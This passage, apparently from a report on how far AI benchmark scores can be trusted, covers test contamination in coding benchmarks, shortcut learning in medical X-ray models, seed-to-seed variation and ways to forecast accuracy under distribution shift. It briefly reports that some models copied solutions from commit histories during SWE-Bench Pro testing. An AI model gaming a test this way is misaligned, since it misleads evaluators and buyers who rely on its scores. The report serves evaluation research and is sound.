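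Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. The effect of memory could therefore have been large enough to explain the rise, though this comparison doesn't prove that it does.

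To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification number. A buyer with access to a model can run a cruder version of this check by giving it the start of a test item and asking for the rest. A correct completion shows that the model was exposed to the item, but not how much that raised its score. Failure is weak evidence that the item is new to the model, since a different prompt might have produced the correct text.

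OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that it is harder and has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. In OpenAI's probe, contamination was rarer there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But in July, five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its support. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) notes that scores on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through luck, lenient grading or memory.

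A model can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code. Cleaning the training data would not have prevented that. An evaluator has to read some of the transcripts or remove the history before the test.

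Tests that depend on unstated details may distort a model's score more than its rank. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined another coding benchmark, in which 25 of 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on an unstated name or file path that an agent could not infer. Pieces of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar pieces without one. Removing the affected tests changed scores and removed an advantage for agents that reproduced the original names, but the overall ranking held up. Ding found almost no such gaps in benchmarks whose tasks had been written or screened to match their tests.

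The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Since the new questions may be harder, the comparison needs a control, such as a model trained before either set existed. Suppose a model scores 88% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while the control falls from 70% to 68%. The control's drop suggests that the new questions are 2 points harder, which leaves 6 points as the estimated effect of exposure to the old questions. With 1,000 questions in each set, the 95% margin around that estimate is about 5 points if the four scores vary independently, so a few dozen new questions would be too few to reliably detect an effect of this size.

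Riddell, Ni and Cohan presented an experiment close to this design in 2024. They took problems from HumanEval and a similar coding set called MBPP, and compared models' performance on problems that closely resembled their training data with performance on problems that did not. Ganhotra reports that performance on the most similar and least similar problems differed by 32% to 62.5%. Memorization does not account for all of that gap, because a problem that resembles many others online is probably a common type, and a model could be better at common types without having seen the problem itself.

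### Shortcuts

A model can score well at identifying collapsed lungs in X-rays by taking a shortcut and detecting chest drains instead. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a drain, so many of the X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" in a hospital's archive also show one. But the patients a hospital most needs to catch don't have a drain yet. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large public X-ray collections fell when the researchers left out the images with drains.

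A random split cannot reveal this, because both parts contain the same mixture of data, as with the startup's blood test for older men. Suppose half the patients are ill, and some mark on the image agrees with the diagnosis in 98% of the source data. A model that uses only the mark will score about 98% on the test set, while a model that uses the lungs and is right 85% of the time everywhere will score 85%. At a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the disease, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's stays at 85%, so the model with the higher test score does worse there.

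In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in text. They used a model, BioBERT, to predict from abstracts of biology papers whether one protein modified another in a particular way. They also built a simple model that used only surface patterns, such as how often the proteins' names appeared and how close together they were. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the simple model's agreement with the correct answers was 0.54 in the training set and 0.55 in the test set, so the random split had preserved the patterns almost exactly. Its agreement with BioBERT's answers was higher, at 0.73 on the test set and 0.85 on new abstracts, which suggests that BioBERT relied on the same patterns.

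On the test set, 62.5% of the modifications that BioBERT reported were real. When experts checked 30 of its confident reports from new abstracts, only 6 (20%) were real. Elangovan and colleagues think the surface patterns may explain the fall. Another possible cause is that the modification is rarer in new abstracts than in the test set, where it made up 12.5% of the cases. If it made up only 2%, and BioBERT's rates of hits and false alarms stayed the same, only about 20% of its reports would be real.

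In 2020, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to find out what such models learn. Like the original groups, they took the X-rays of infected patients and the other X-rays from different sources. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections to predict the diagnosis.

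The models did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the Spanish images, which looked safer because infected and uninfected patients came from one region. Those models also did much worse on the other dataset. However, the Spanish negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals at a later date.

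The researchers then tested other explanations for the gap. It was no smaller for simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning the differences between collections. It also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They made this check because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the images from published papers might have shown more obvious disease.

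To see which features the models used, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and, often, the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of those letters differed between the collections. The researchers then tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap divided the model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by about 280, enough to turn a 95% probability into 6%, and raised the odds for the negative image. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output far less. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

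This check exposes only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to test. It is still useful after a model has done well elsewhere, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed in similar ways in both of their datasets, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may have had nothing to do with the lungs. External validation on one new hospital's data would have missed this shortcut.

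Cleaning images may not remove the shortcuts a model can learn from them. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (July 2026), Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues tested this on breast X-rays from a Canadian screening program, a Chinese collection and an American collection made from scanned film. They erased labels and markers, cropped every image to the breast, turned all the breasts to face the same way and rescaled the brightness. They then trained a classifier to identify which collection an image came from, and it was right for 98.8% to 100% of the images, depending on the collection. Differences in the scanners, the film or the patients were still detectable after the cleaning.

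The researchers also trained models to find suspicious images in the Canadian program. Almost all the women in that program are healthy, so the researchers tried adding cancers and other abnormal cases from the other two collections to the training set. They measured the result with the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen suspicious image above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the share of suspicious images each model caught when all the models used the same cutoff.

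| Training data | AUC on the Canadian test set | Suspicious images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian only | 0.737 | 66% |
| Canadian + Chinese abnormal cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| Canadian + American abnormal cases | 0.640 | 55% |
| Canadian + both | 0.620 | 53% |

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues think the added cases taught the models to recognize where an image came from. Every outside image was abnormal, so looking foreign predicted "abnormal" in training but didn't help on Canadian images. The near-perfect classifier shows that this shortcut was available, but not that the screening models used it. The researchers also tested the models on mixtures that included outside abnormal images but no outside normal ones, and the AUC was only about 0.65. A model that equated "foreign" with "abnormal" should have done very well on those mixtures, unless the outside cases were a small part of them,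 so this result counts against their explanation. The outside cancers were also easier to see than the subtle ones in a screening program, and learning from obvious cases may have caused some of the harm. Normal images from the same outside sources would have broken the link between origin and diagnosis, but neither collection had any.

A developer can first train a classifier to predict an image's source, which takes little work and needs no diagnoses from the target domain. If the classifier succeeds and the sources differ in their share of positive cases, the developer has to show that the main model isn't using the same signal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more specific check using "detectives", classifiers that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate infected from uninfected patients,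 the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled. The detectives found no such problem in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### Equal scores, different models

If a shortcut works on the training data, every model trained on that data is likely to learn it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied a failure that instead varies between training runs. A neural network usually starts from random numbers and is trained on examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the *seed*. Changing the seed normally has almost no effect on the test score, so developers tend to treat the resulting models as interchangeable.

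D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They ran all 50 models on *stress tests*, sets of inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Some inputs were heavily distorted ImageNet pictures, and others came from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. They repeated the experiment with 30 versions of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across the retrained models in brackets.

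| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 models' scores varied about 24 times as much as on the ordinary test set. A model might score 24% or 15% depending on its random seed. Scores on the ordinary test set didn't help to tell these models apart, because their correlation with scores on distorted images was too weak to distinguish from zero.

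However, the average drop in score was much larger than the differences between models. The typical model lost 56 points on pixelated images, and even the best seed would have recovered only a small part of that. All 50 models did about equally badly on ObjectNet overall, but any two of them disagreed on an average of 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures in the same categories. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore give quite different results for the same patient or customer.

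The paper's medical results are more mixed. Ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar camera type than on the standard test set, even after the researchers allowed for the smaller number of images. Two of the versions gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions also seemed to vary more for some skin types than for the test set as a whole. However, only one of the four skin types tested gave a result that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

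For language models, the researchers used BERT, a 2018 model that developers first train on a large body of general text and then *fine-tune*, or train further, for a particular task. They did the general training five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. All 100 models were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate at identifying whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers then gave the models sentences in which grammar determines the answer but a stereotype about who does which job could interfere. They measured how closely each model's gender associations tracked the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and on a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Test accuracy predicted little or none of this variation. The seeds used in general training and fine-tuning both mattered, so when a company fine-tunes somebody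 else's model, the result depends partly on a seed the company didn't choose.

D'Amour and colleagues reproduced earlier findings of similar instability in BERT models on tests designed to catch shortcuts in logical inference. Evidence on today's far larger language models is thin, in part because training one from scratch 50 times would cost too much. Fine-tuning is cheaper, so a firm that adapts a model to its own work can still repeat that step with different seeds.

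A developer can check for underspecification by retraining the model several times, changing only the seed, and comparing the results on data with the shift that the buyer expects. Similar scores are reassuring about the training procedure, but only for that shift. If one in five models from a procedure would fail in the new setting, there is an 11% chance that none of ten retrained models will fail (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Fourteen retrainings bring that chance below 5%. A developer who uses the shifted data to pick the best of the ten models will need other data to score it, because selection inflates the score, just as it made the luckiest of 100 models look 3 points better than it was.

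Most buyers can't retrain a vendor's model, but they can ask whether the vendor has done so and how much the results varied. They can also repeat their own tests after every update, since the updated model may behave differently even if the vendor reports the same benchmark score as before.

### Larger and more varied training data

There is good evidence for part of what many engineers would argue, that these problems come from small, narrow datasets and will go away with more training data. BiT, which had trained on far more images than ResNet-50, was more than twice as accurate on pixelated images and on ObjectNet. It was also a larger model, so the extra data can't explain all of the improvement. BiT's results still varied from one retraining to the next, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than twice as much as ResNet-50's.

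Recent coding models also do well on tasks that they can hardly have memorized. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested seven models on 100 new tasks that working engineers had written for 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 63.7%. Models that could only repeat old fixes would not have come close to 67%. The gap between these scores and those on SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure contamination, because Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models and gave partial credit. Pigott has kept 76 of the tasks private to limit future contamination.

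Training on more data makes contamination worse, since a larger sweep of the internet is more likely to include the test. The retirement of SWE-bench Verified in 2026 involved some of the most extensively trained models in the world. Developers can filter known test items out of the training data, but copies and discussions of them are harder to catch. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both published coding scores in 2026 with footnotes about possible memorization.

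The source of extra training data affects shortcut learning more than the amount does. In the Canadian mammography study, the best model started from a network already trained on other mammograms and reached an AUC of 0.737. An earlier study by Abdikenov and colleagues used images from the same program but no such pretraining, and its models reached at most 0.621. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that pretraining on a broad set of mammograms helped. But when the Canadian study added abnormal cases from abroad, most of the advantage disappeared.

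Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues say that research on pooling mammograms is divided. Some studies report that data from more sites and scanners improve performance elsewhere, while others find that combining sources does not reliably restore the performance a model loses in a new setting. They say the gains typically appear only when researchers directly address differences between sources, for example by adjusting the images to look alike. Their own experiment used one fixed network and one regional program, so a model that could adapt more fully to the new images might have benefited from them.

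To weaken a shortcut with extra data, a developer needs cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for the drain used to treat them, these would be X-rays of patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, and of patients who still have a drain after the lung has recovered. Another 100,000 X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs appear together would reinforce the shortcut. When a vendor cites the size of its training set, the buyer can ask how many of these counterexamples it contains and how the model scored on them separately.

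## Forecasting performance in a new setting without labelled data from it

Even if a vendor shows that its test set did not leak and that its model does not rely on any of the shortcuts people thought to check, the hospital still has to predict how the model will do on its own patients. Often it has no confirmed diagnoses to check the model against, because producing them takes specialists' time. The test score is then the hospital's main evidence, and for image classifiers, at least, there is a good case that the score is useful.

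### Collecting a test set twice

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set for ImageNet. They took new pictures from Flickr, the photo site used for the original set, and chose uploads from a similar period. They hired workers on the same online platform to label the pictures using the original instructions. They then tested existing models on 10,000 of the new pictures. They also made a new test set of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

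Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. The top model on the old ImageNet pictures fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new ones. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

The newest models lost the least accuracy, which suggests that the drop did not come from a decade of tuning models to the old test pictures. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to tune against. Chance could not explain the drop either, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could get the old scores back almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures they had collected.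 Small details of how people filtered the pictures therefore changed accuracy by more than ten points, even though the experiment was designed to keep everything the same.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same regularity holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple ones that look up similar training examples to large neural networks. They scored each model in its source domain and a target domain, and plotted one score against the other. For many pairs of domains, the points fell close to a single line.

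The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line in percentages would eventually have to bend. The researchers used the *probit* of each accuracy, which is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 90% is 1.28 and that of 95% is 1.64. The relation is

probit(target accuracy) = slope × probit(source accuracy) + intercept.

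With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy in the source domain has a target probit of 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, or an accuracy of about 78%. A model with 95% source accuracy has a target probit of 1.64 − 0.5 = 1.14, or about 87%. The 5-point lead in the source domain becomes a 9-point lead in the target domain.

The line often fit the scores very closely. R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet pictures. It was 0.984 for satellite photographs taken several years after the training data, even though the target score there was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the same line.

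Forecasting from a source score, however, requires the slope and the intercept, which differ from one shift to another. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives fitted values for several shifts. The last column below gives the forecast from each pair of values for a model that scores 90% in the source domain.

| Shift | Slope | Intercept | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
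| Satellite photographs, later years | 0.952 | −0.163 | 85% |
| ImageNet, re-collected | 0.946 | −0.309 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, a later re-collection | 0.768 | −0.287 | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 75% |

The formula works very well with the right row. For AlexNet, which originally scored 56.5%, the ImageNet row gives 43.9%, a tenth of a point from what Recht and colleagues measured. But a hospital with a new scanner does not know whether its shift is more like fog or snow. It has to get the slope and intercept from labelled target data or assume that its shift resembles one already measured. If it had labelled target data, it could score the model on that data directly. The line is mainly useful to someone who knows how several older models did in the target domain and wants to forecast a new model's score without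 access to the cases.

### Rankings on very different data

We can predict how models will rank in a new setting without knowing the line's slope or intercept, as long as the line goes up. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether a ranking holds on ImageNot, the dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. A program chose its pictures by matching their web captions to the category names, and no person checked the labels. Nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot.

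The researchers trained each of the nine designs from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. Their result is useful to an engineer choosing which design to train on new data. It is less useful to a buyer, who runs a finished model on cases it was not trained for.

The result has limits even for designs. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six tasks set up for practical purposes, such as grading diabetic eye disease. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, each extra point on ImageNet came with 0.29 points on a task with images of human proteins, but only 0.01 points on the eye disease task. On four of the six tasks, newer designs brought little or no gain. More varied training images still raised the eye disease scores, so those scores had not hit a ceiling.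 Fang and colleagues point out that earlier studies, in which ImageNet gains carried over better, had used pictures scraped from the web, as ImageNet did. ImageNot's pictures also come from the web.

For language models, the closest evidence is a set of correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, and found that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for different kinds.

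If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that the two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. But buyers rarely choose between random models. Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks have results for models released years apart, and any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. For two rivals released in the same month, the chance that the benchmarks disagree on their order is probably higher than 23%. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five models scored on both benchmarks.

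### When equal scores lead to different results

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to the line in the same paper. In the most worrying one, models classified slides of lymph node tissue as tumor or normal. The target slides came from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy in the source domain ranged from about 50%, no better than random guessing, to 95% in the target domain. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so differences in random seeds don't fully explain it.

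Better source scores can also go with worse target scores, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They also point out that many researchers use source accuracy to decide which models to keep. Where the relation is inverse, these researchers discard the models that would have done best on the target data, so they never discover the inverse relation.

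### Subsets where better models do worse

Target accuracy is an average over many kinds of cases, so even a strong upward line can hide some for which the line slopes downward. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built OODSelect, a method for finding such cases. They applied it to chest X-rays as follows.

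1. The researchers trained 1,800 models to separate chest X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one. The training images came from four collections, and the models differed in design, starting point and settings.
2. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the same four collections.
3. They ran every model on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection and recorded which images each model got right.
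4. They chose a subset size, such as 55,000 images, and searched for the subset of that size on which target accuracy had the lowest correlation with source accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the program gave each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights step by step, with a penalty if they did not add up to 55,000.
5. They used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose between search results. They calculated the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

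Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation was 0.86. On the selected 55,000 images, it was −0.60. (A separate calculation in the paper, which used resampling, gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size.)

It may seem odd that 77% of the images can show a negative relation while the total shows a strong positive one. Suppose a better model gains 10 points in the source domain, loses 2 points on the selected images and gains 20 points on the rest. Its overall change in the target domain is

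0.77 × (−2) + 0.23 × 20 = +3.1 points.

The large gain on the smaller group outweighs the small loss on the larger one, so a hospital that looked only at the total would see an improvement.

### Does the search stack the deck?

Anyone who searches enough subsets will find a bad one, so the result needs controls. Salaudeen and colleagues first drew random subsets. With 55,000 random images, the correlation was 0.84, almost the same as for the full set, so leaving out images does not by itself reverse it.

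To check whether OODSelect had merely collected difficult or mislabelled X-rays, they also selected the images that models most often got wrong. The correlation was about zero for sets of up to 1,000 such images, fell to −0.44 at 7,500, and rose to 0.84 at 55,000. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the pattern in the smaller subsets, but not in the large one.

The negative correlation remained in held-out models, which the search had not used, though it was weaker when they came from a different design family than the models the search had used. The held-out models are the best control because the correlation should have disappeared in them if the search had only exploited accidents in the models it used.

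These controls make luck an unlikely explanation, but the researchers tested the subsets on held-out models and not on held-out images, so the experiment does not show how to recognize the affected patients among new arrivals. Medical records gave only faint clues. For example, one label for conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. Picking the target images that looked least like the source images did not find the negative subsets either, so a hospital cannot protect these patients just by setting aside X-rays that look unusual.

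The figure of 55,000 is the size of the largest subset that still has a clearly negative correlation, which is what Salaudeen and colleagues recommend reporting. Such a subset can include many images on which better models do slightly better, provided that others lower the average. The correlation was −0.99 at 30,000 images and about zero at 60,000. The result therefore does not mean that 77% of patients would be worse off with the better model. The correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is lost, because even a half-point loss gives a strong correlation if it recurs in model after model.

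By the same criterion, the negative subsets reached about half of a set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or harmless, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, and only 6% of a set of sketches, where the usual line holds for nearly all the data.

Models that learn from both pictures and text were an exception. When the researchers used such models without training them on the source data, accuracy in the source domain and on the selected subsets rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the two sets of images were either both new to these models or both in their training data, so the experiment did not compare a familiar domain with an unfamiliar one. Any forecast for a general-purpose model with secret training data has the same problem, because nobody outside the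 company knows its source domain.

### Which shifts the benchmarks contain

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line can appear often even if shortcuts are common, because the popular benchmarks contain the wrong shifts. Suppose a shortcut helps in the source domain and misleads in the target domain. The models that use it most will gain accuracy in the first and lose it in the second, so the two scores cannot rise together. If they do rise together, the shift did not make the shortcut misleading, and the benchmark cannot show whether the models depend on it. The paper's audit found that most of the leading benchmarks for this purpose show the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the same research, reports the resulting advice to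 prefer benchmarks without the line when testing for shortcuts.

Salaudeen, Zhang and their coauthors argue that a harmful association can hold in both the training data and the target domain. They are responding to the view that a correlation that survives the move to a new domain should count as a real signal. Many of these benchmarks contain real shifts, between hospitals or cameras, so if shortcuts seldom do harm there, they may seldom do harm at all. But if occupation and gender are linked in both domains, a model that uses the link may keep its average accuracy and still fail the people who do not fit the pattern.

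Neither side can say how often a new shift will follow the line, because nobody has drawn a random sample of the shifts that buyers face. Researchers chose the benchmark shifts, often because the data were available. An R² of 0.99 on each of ten benchmarks does not mean that an eleventh shift, at a particular hospital, has a 99% chance of following the line.

We have better evidence on when source and target scores stop following a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group made up 90% of the source cases and another made up 10%. The two groups were equal in size in the target domain. In one kind of dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so models could use the background as a shortcut that worked for the majority but misled them on the minority. The scores followed a curve,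 which bent more when the shortcut was stronger. Along some parts of the curve, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

This affects how a buyer would choose between two hypothetical models. The first is 90% accurate on the majority and 60% on the minority, and the second is 95% accurate on the majority and 50% on the minority.

| | Source score (90% majority) | Target score (50% majority) |
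|---|---|---|
| First model | 87% | 75% |
| Second model | 90.5% | 72.5% |

The second model wins on the test set and loses in the target domain.

Wrong labels in the training data can also make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite photographs, where models could use the region as a shortcut for identifying what the picture showed. With correct labels, source and target accuracy rose together. The researchers then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained models until they had memorized every label, and the relation became negative. When training stopped before the models memorized the wrong labels, the relation stayed positive but was weaker.

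A model cannot learn a wrong label from what the picture shows, so it has to use an irrelevant detail that sets that picture apart. Relying on such details may do little harm on more data from the source domain, but the details can change in a new domain. In simulations, more training data with the same share of wrong labels raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. A noise rate of one half is extreme, and the effect also depended on the shortcut, so this is a warning about the two faults combined. A buyer can ask the vendor how often a second expert disagreed with the training labels and whether the model fits its training set perfectly.

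### Whether one external success predicts another

A vendor might offer a good result on one outside dataset as evidence that its model generalizes. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a small sample from one dataset, and tested it on seven other datasets at many points during training.

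No model did well on every dataset. After fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on held-out SNLI items and 86.0% on MNLI, a similar dataset. It scored 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who had tested it only on MNLI would have thought it generalized well.

Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether a model's success on one outside dataset predicts its success on another beyond what the source score already predicts. For each point in training, they estimated the outside score expected from the model's source score and subtracted it from the actual outside score. If a model were learning a general skill, these differences should rise and fall together across datasets. In some cases they did, and in others one rose as the other fell. The pattern depended on the model and was no clearer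 for larger models.

The method deliberately removes the part of performance that the source score explains, so source scores could still be useful for predicting target scores. The result counts against treating success in one external domain as a guarantee of success in others. The researchers tested models with at most 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on only one task, with at most 128 training examples, so current frontier models could behave differently.

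### Estimates from cases without answers

A hospital usually has plenty of its own X-rays long before it has verified diagnoses for them. Several methods use such unlabelled cases to estimate a model's accuracy, but all of them need an assumption in place of the missing labels.

The simplest method is to use the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. A classifier typically gives each possible answer a probability, and if those probabilities are accurate, 85% of the answers in a set with an average confidence of 85% will be right. A developer can check this in the source domain and correct the probabilities there. But the correction often fails in a new domain, where models tend to stay confident even when their accuracy drops.

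Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a variant that does not need trustworthy probabilities. Suppose a model is right on 90% of source cases. The evaluator finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If 78% of the hospital's own cases exceed 0.7, the forecast accuracy for the hospital is 78%. In experiments with images and text, these forecasts were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of cases above the cutoff still matches the model's accuracy in the new domain. This assumption fails for a model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, because it may be very confident that a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain is healthy.

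Another approach uses agreement between models, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Baek and colleagues found that when neural networks' source and target accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer fall on nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source cases and 78% of target cases, and another pair agrees on 95% and 87%. These are the figures from the earlier example, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5, and a network with 92% accuracy in the source domain should have about 82% in the target domain. An evaluator would normally use many pairs.

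Widely scattered agreement points are a warning that the method's forecasts may be unreliable. On the tissue slides where accuracy was widely scattered, agreement was too, with an R² of only 0.23. Where the agreement points did form a line, forecasts were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. Individual forecasts can be further off, even when the line fits almost perfectly. For the later re-collection of CIFAR-10, the agreement line has an R² of 0.996, but for a model with 90% accuracy in the source domain it implies 80% in the new setting, while the accuracy line implies 76%.

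The forecast also depends on the networks making different mistakes. If they all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the same wrong answers. Liang and colleagues found that forecasts from agreement are systematically too high when the training data contain shortcuts. The method also needs several networks trained on the same source data, which a buyer can get only with the vendor's help. The match between the two lines did not hold for other kinds of classifier.

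Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, warn that estimates that are accurate on average can badly understate the error for a sizeable share of shifts. They aim instead for a limit that the error should not exceed. The evaluator trains a second classifier to agree with the model on source cases and disagree with it as much as possible on target cases. The less the second classifier disagrees with the model on target cases, the lower the limit on the model's error there.

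The reasoning takes one step. A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the correct answers, so

target error = source error + (disagreement with the truth in the target − disagreement with the truth in the source).

The part in brackets is unknown, but the evaluator can measure the same difference for the rival. Suppose the model's source error is 5%, and the rival disagrees with it on 2% of source cases and 17% of target cases. If the model's disagreement with the true labels has grown by no more than its disagreement with the rival, the target error is at most 5 + (17 − 2) = 20%, plus a margin for the limited number of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg report that this condition held in practically all of their experiments. However, those experiments used benchmarks, and the same uncertainty applies about which shifts the benchmarks contain.

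### Why no method works for every shift

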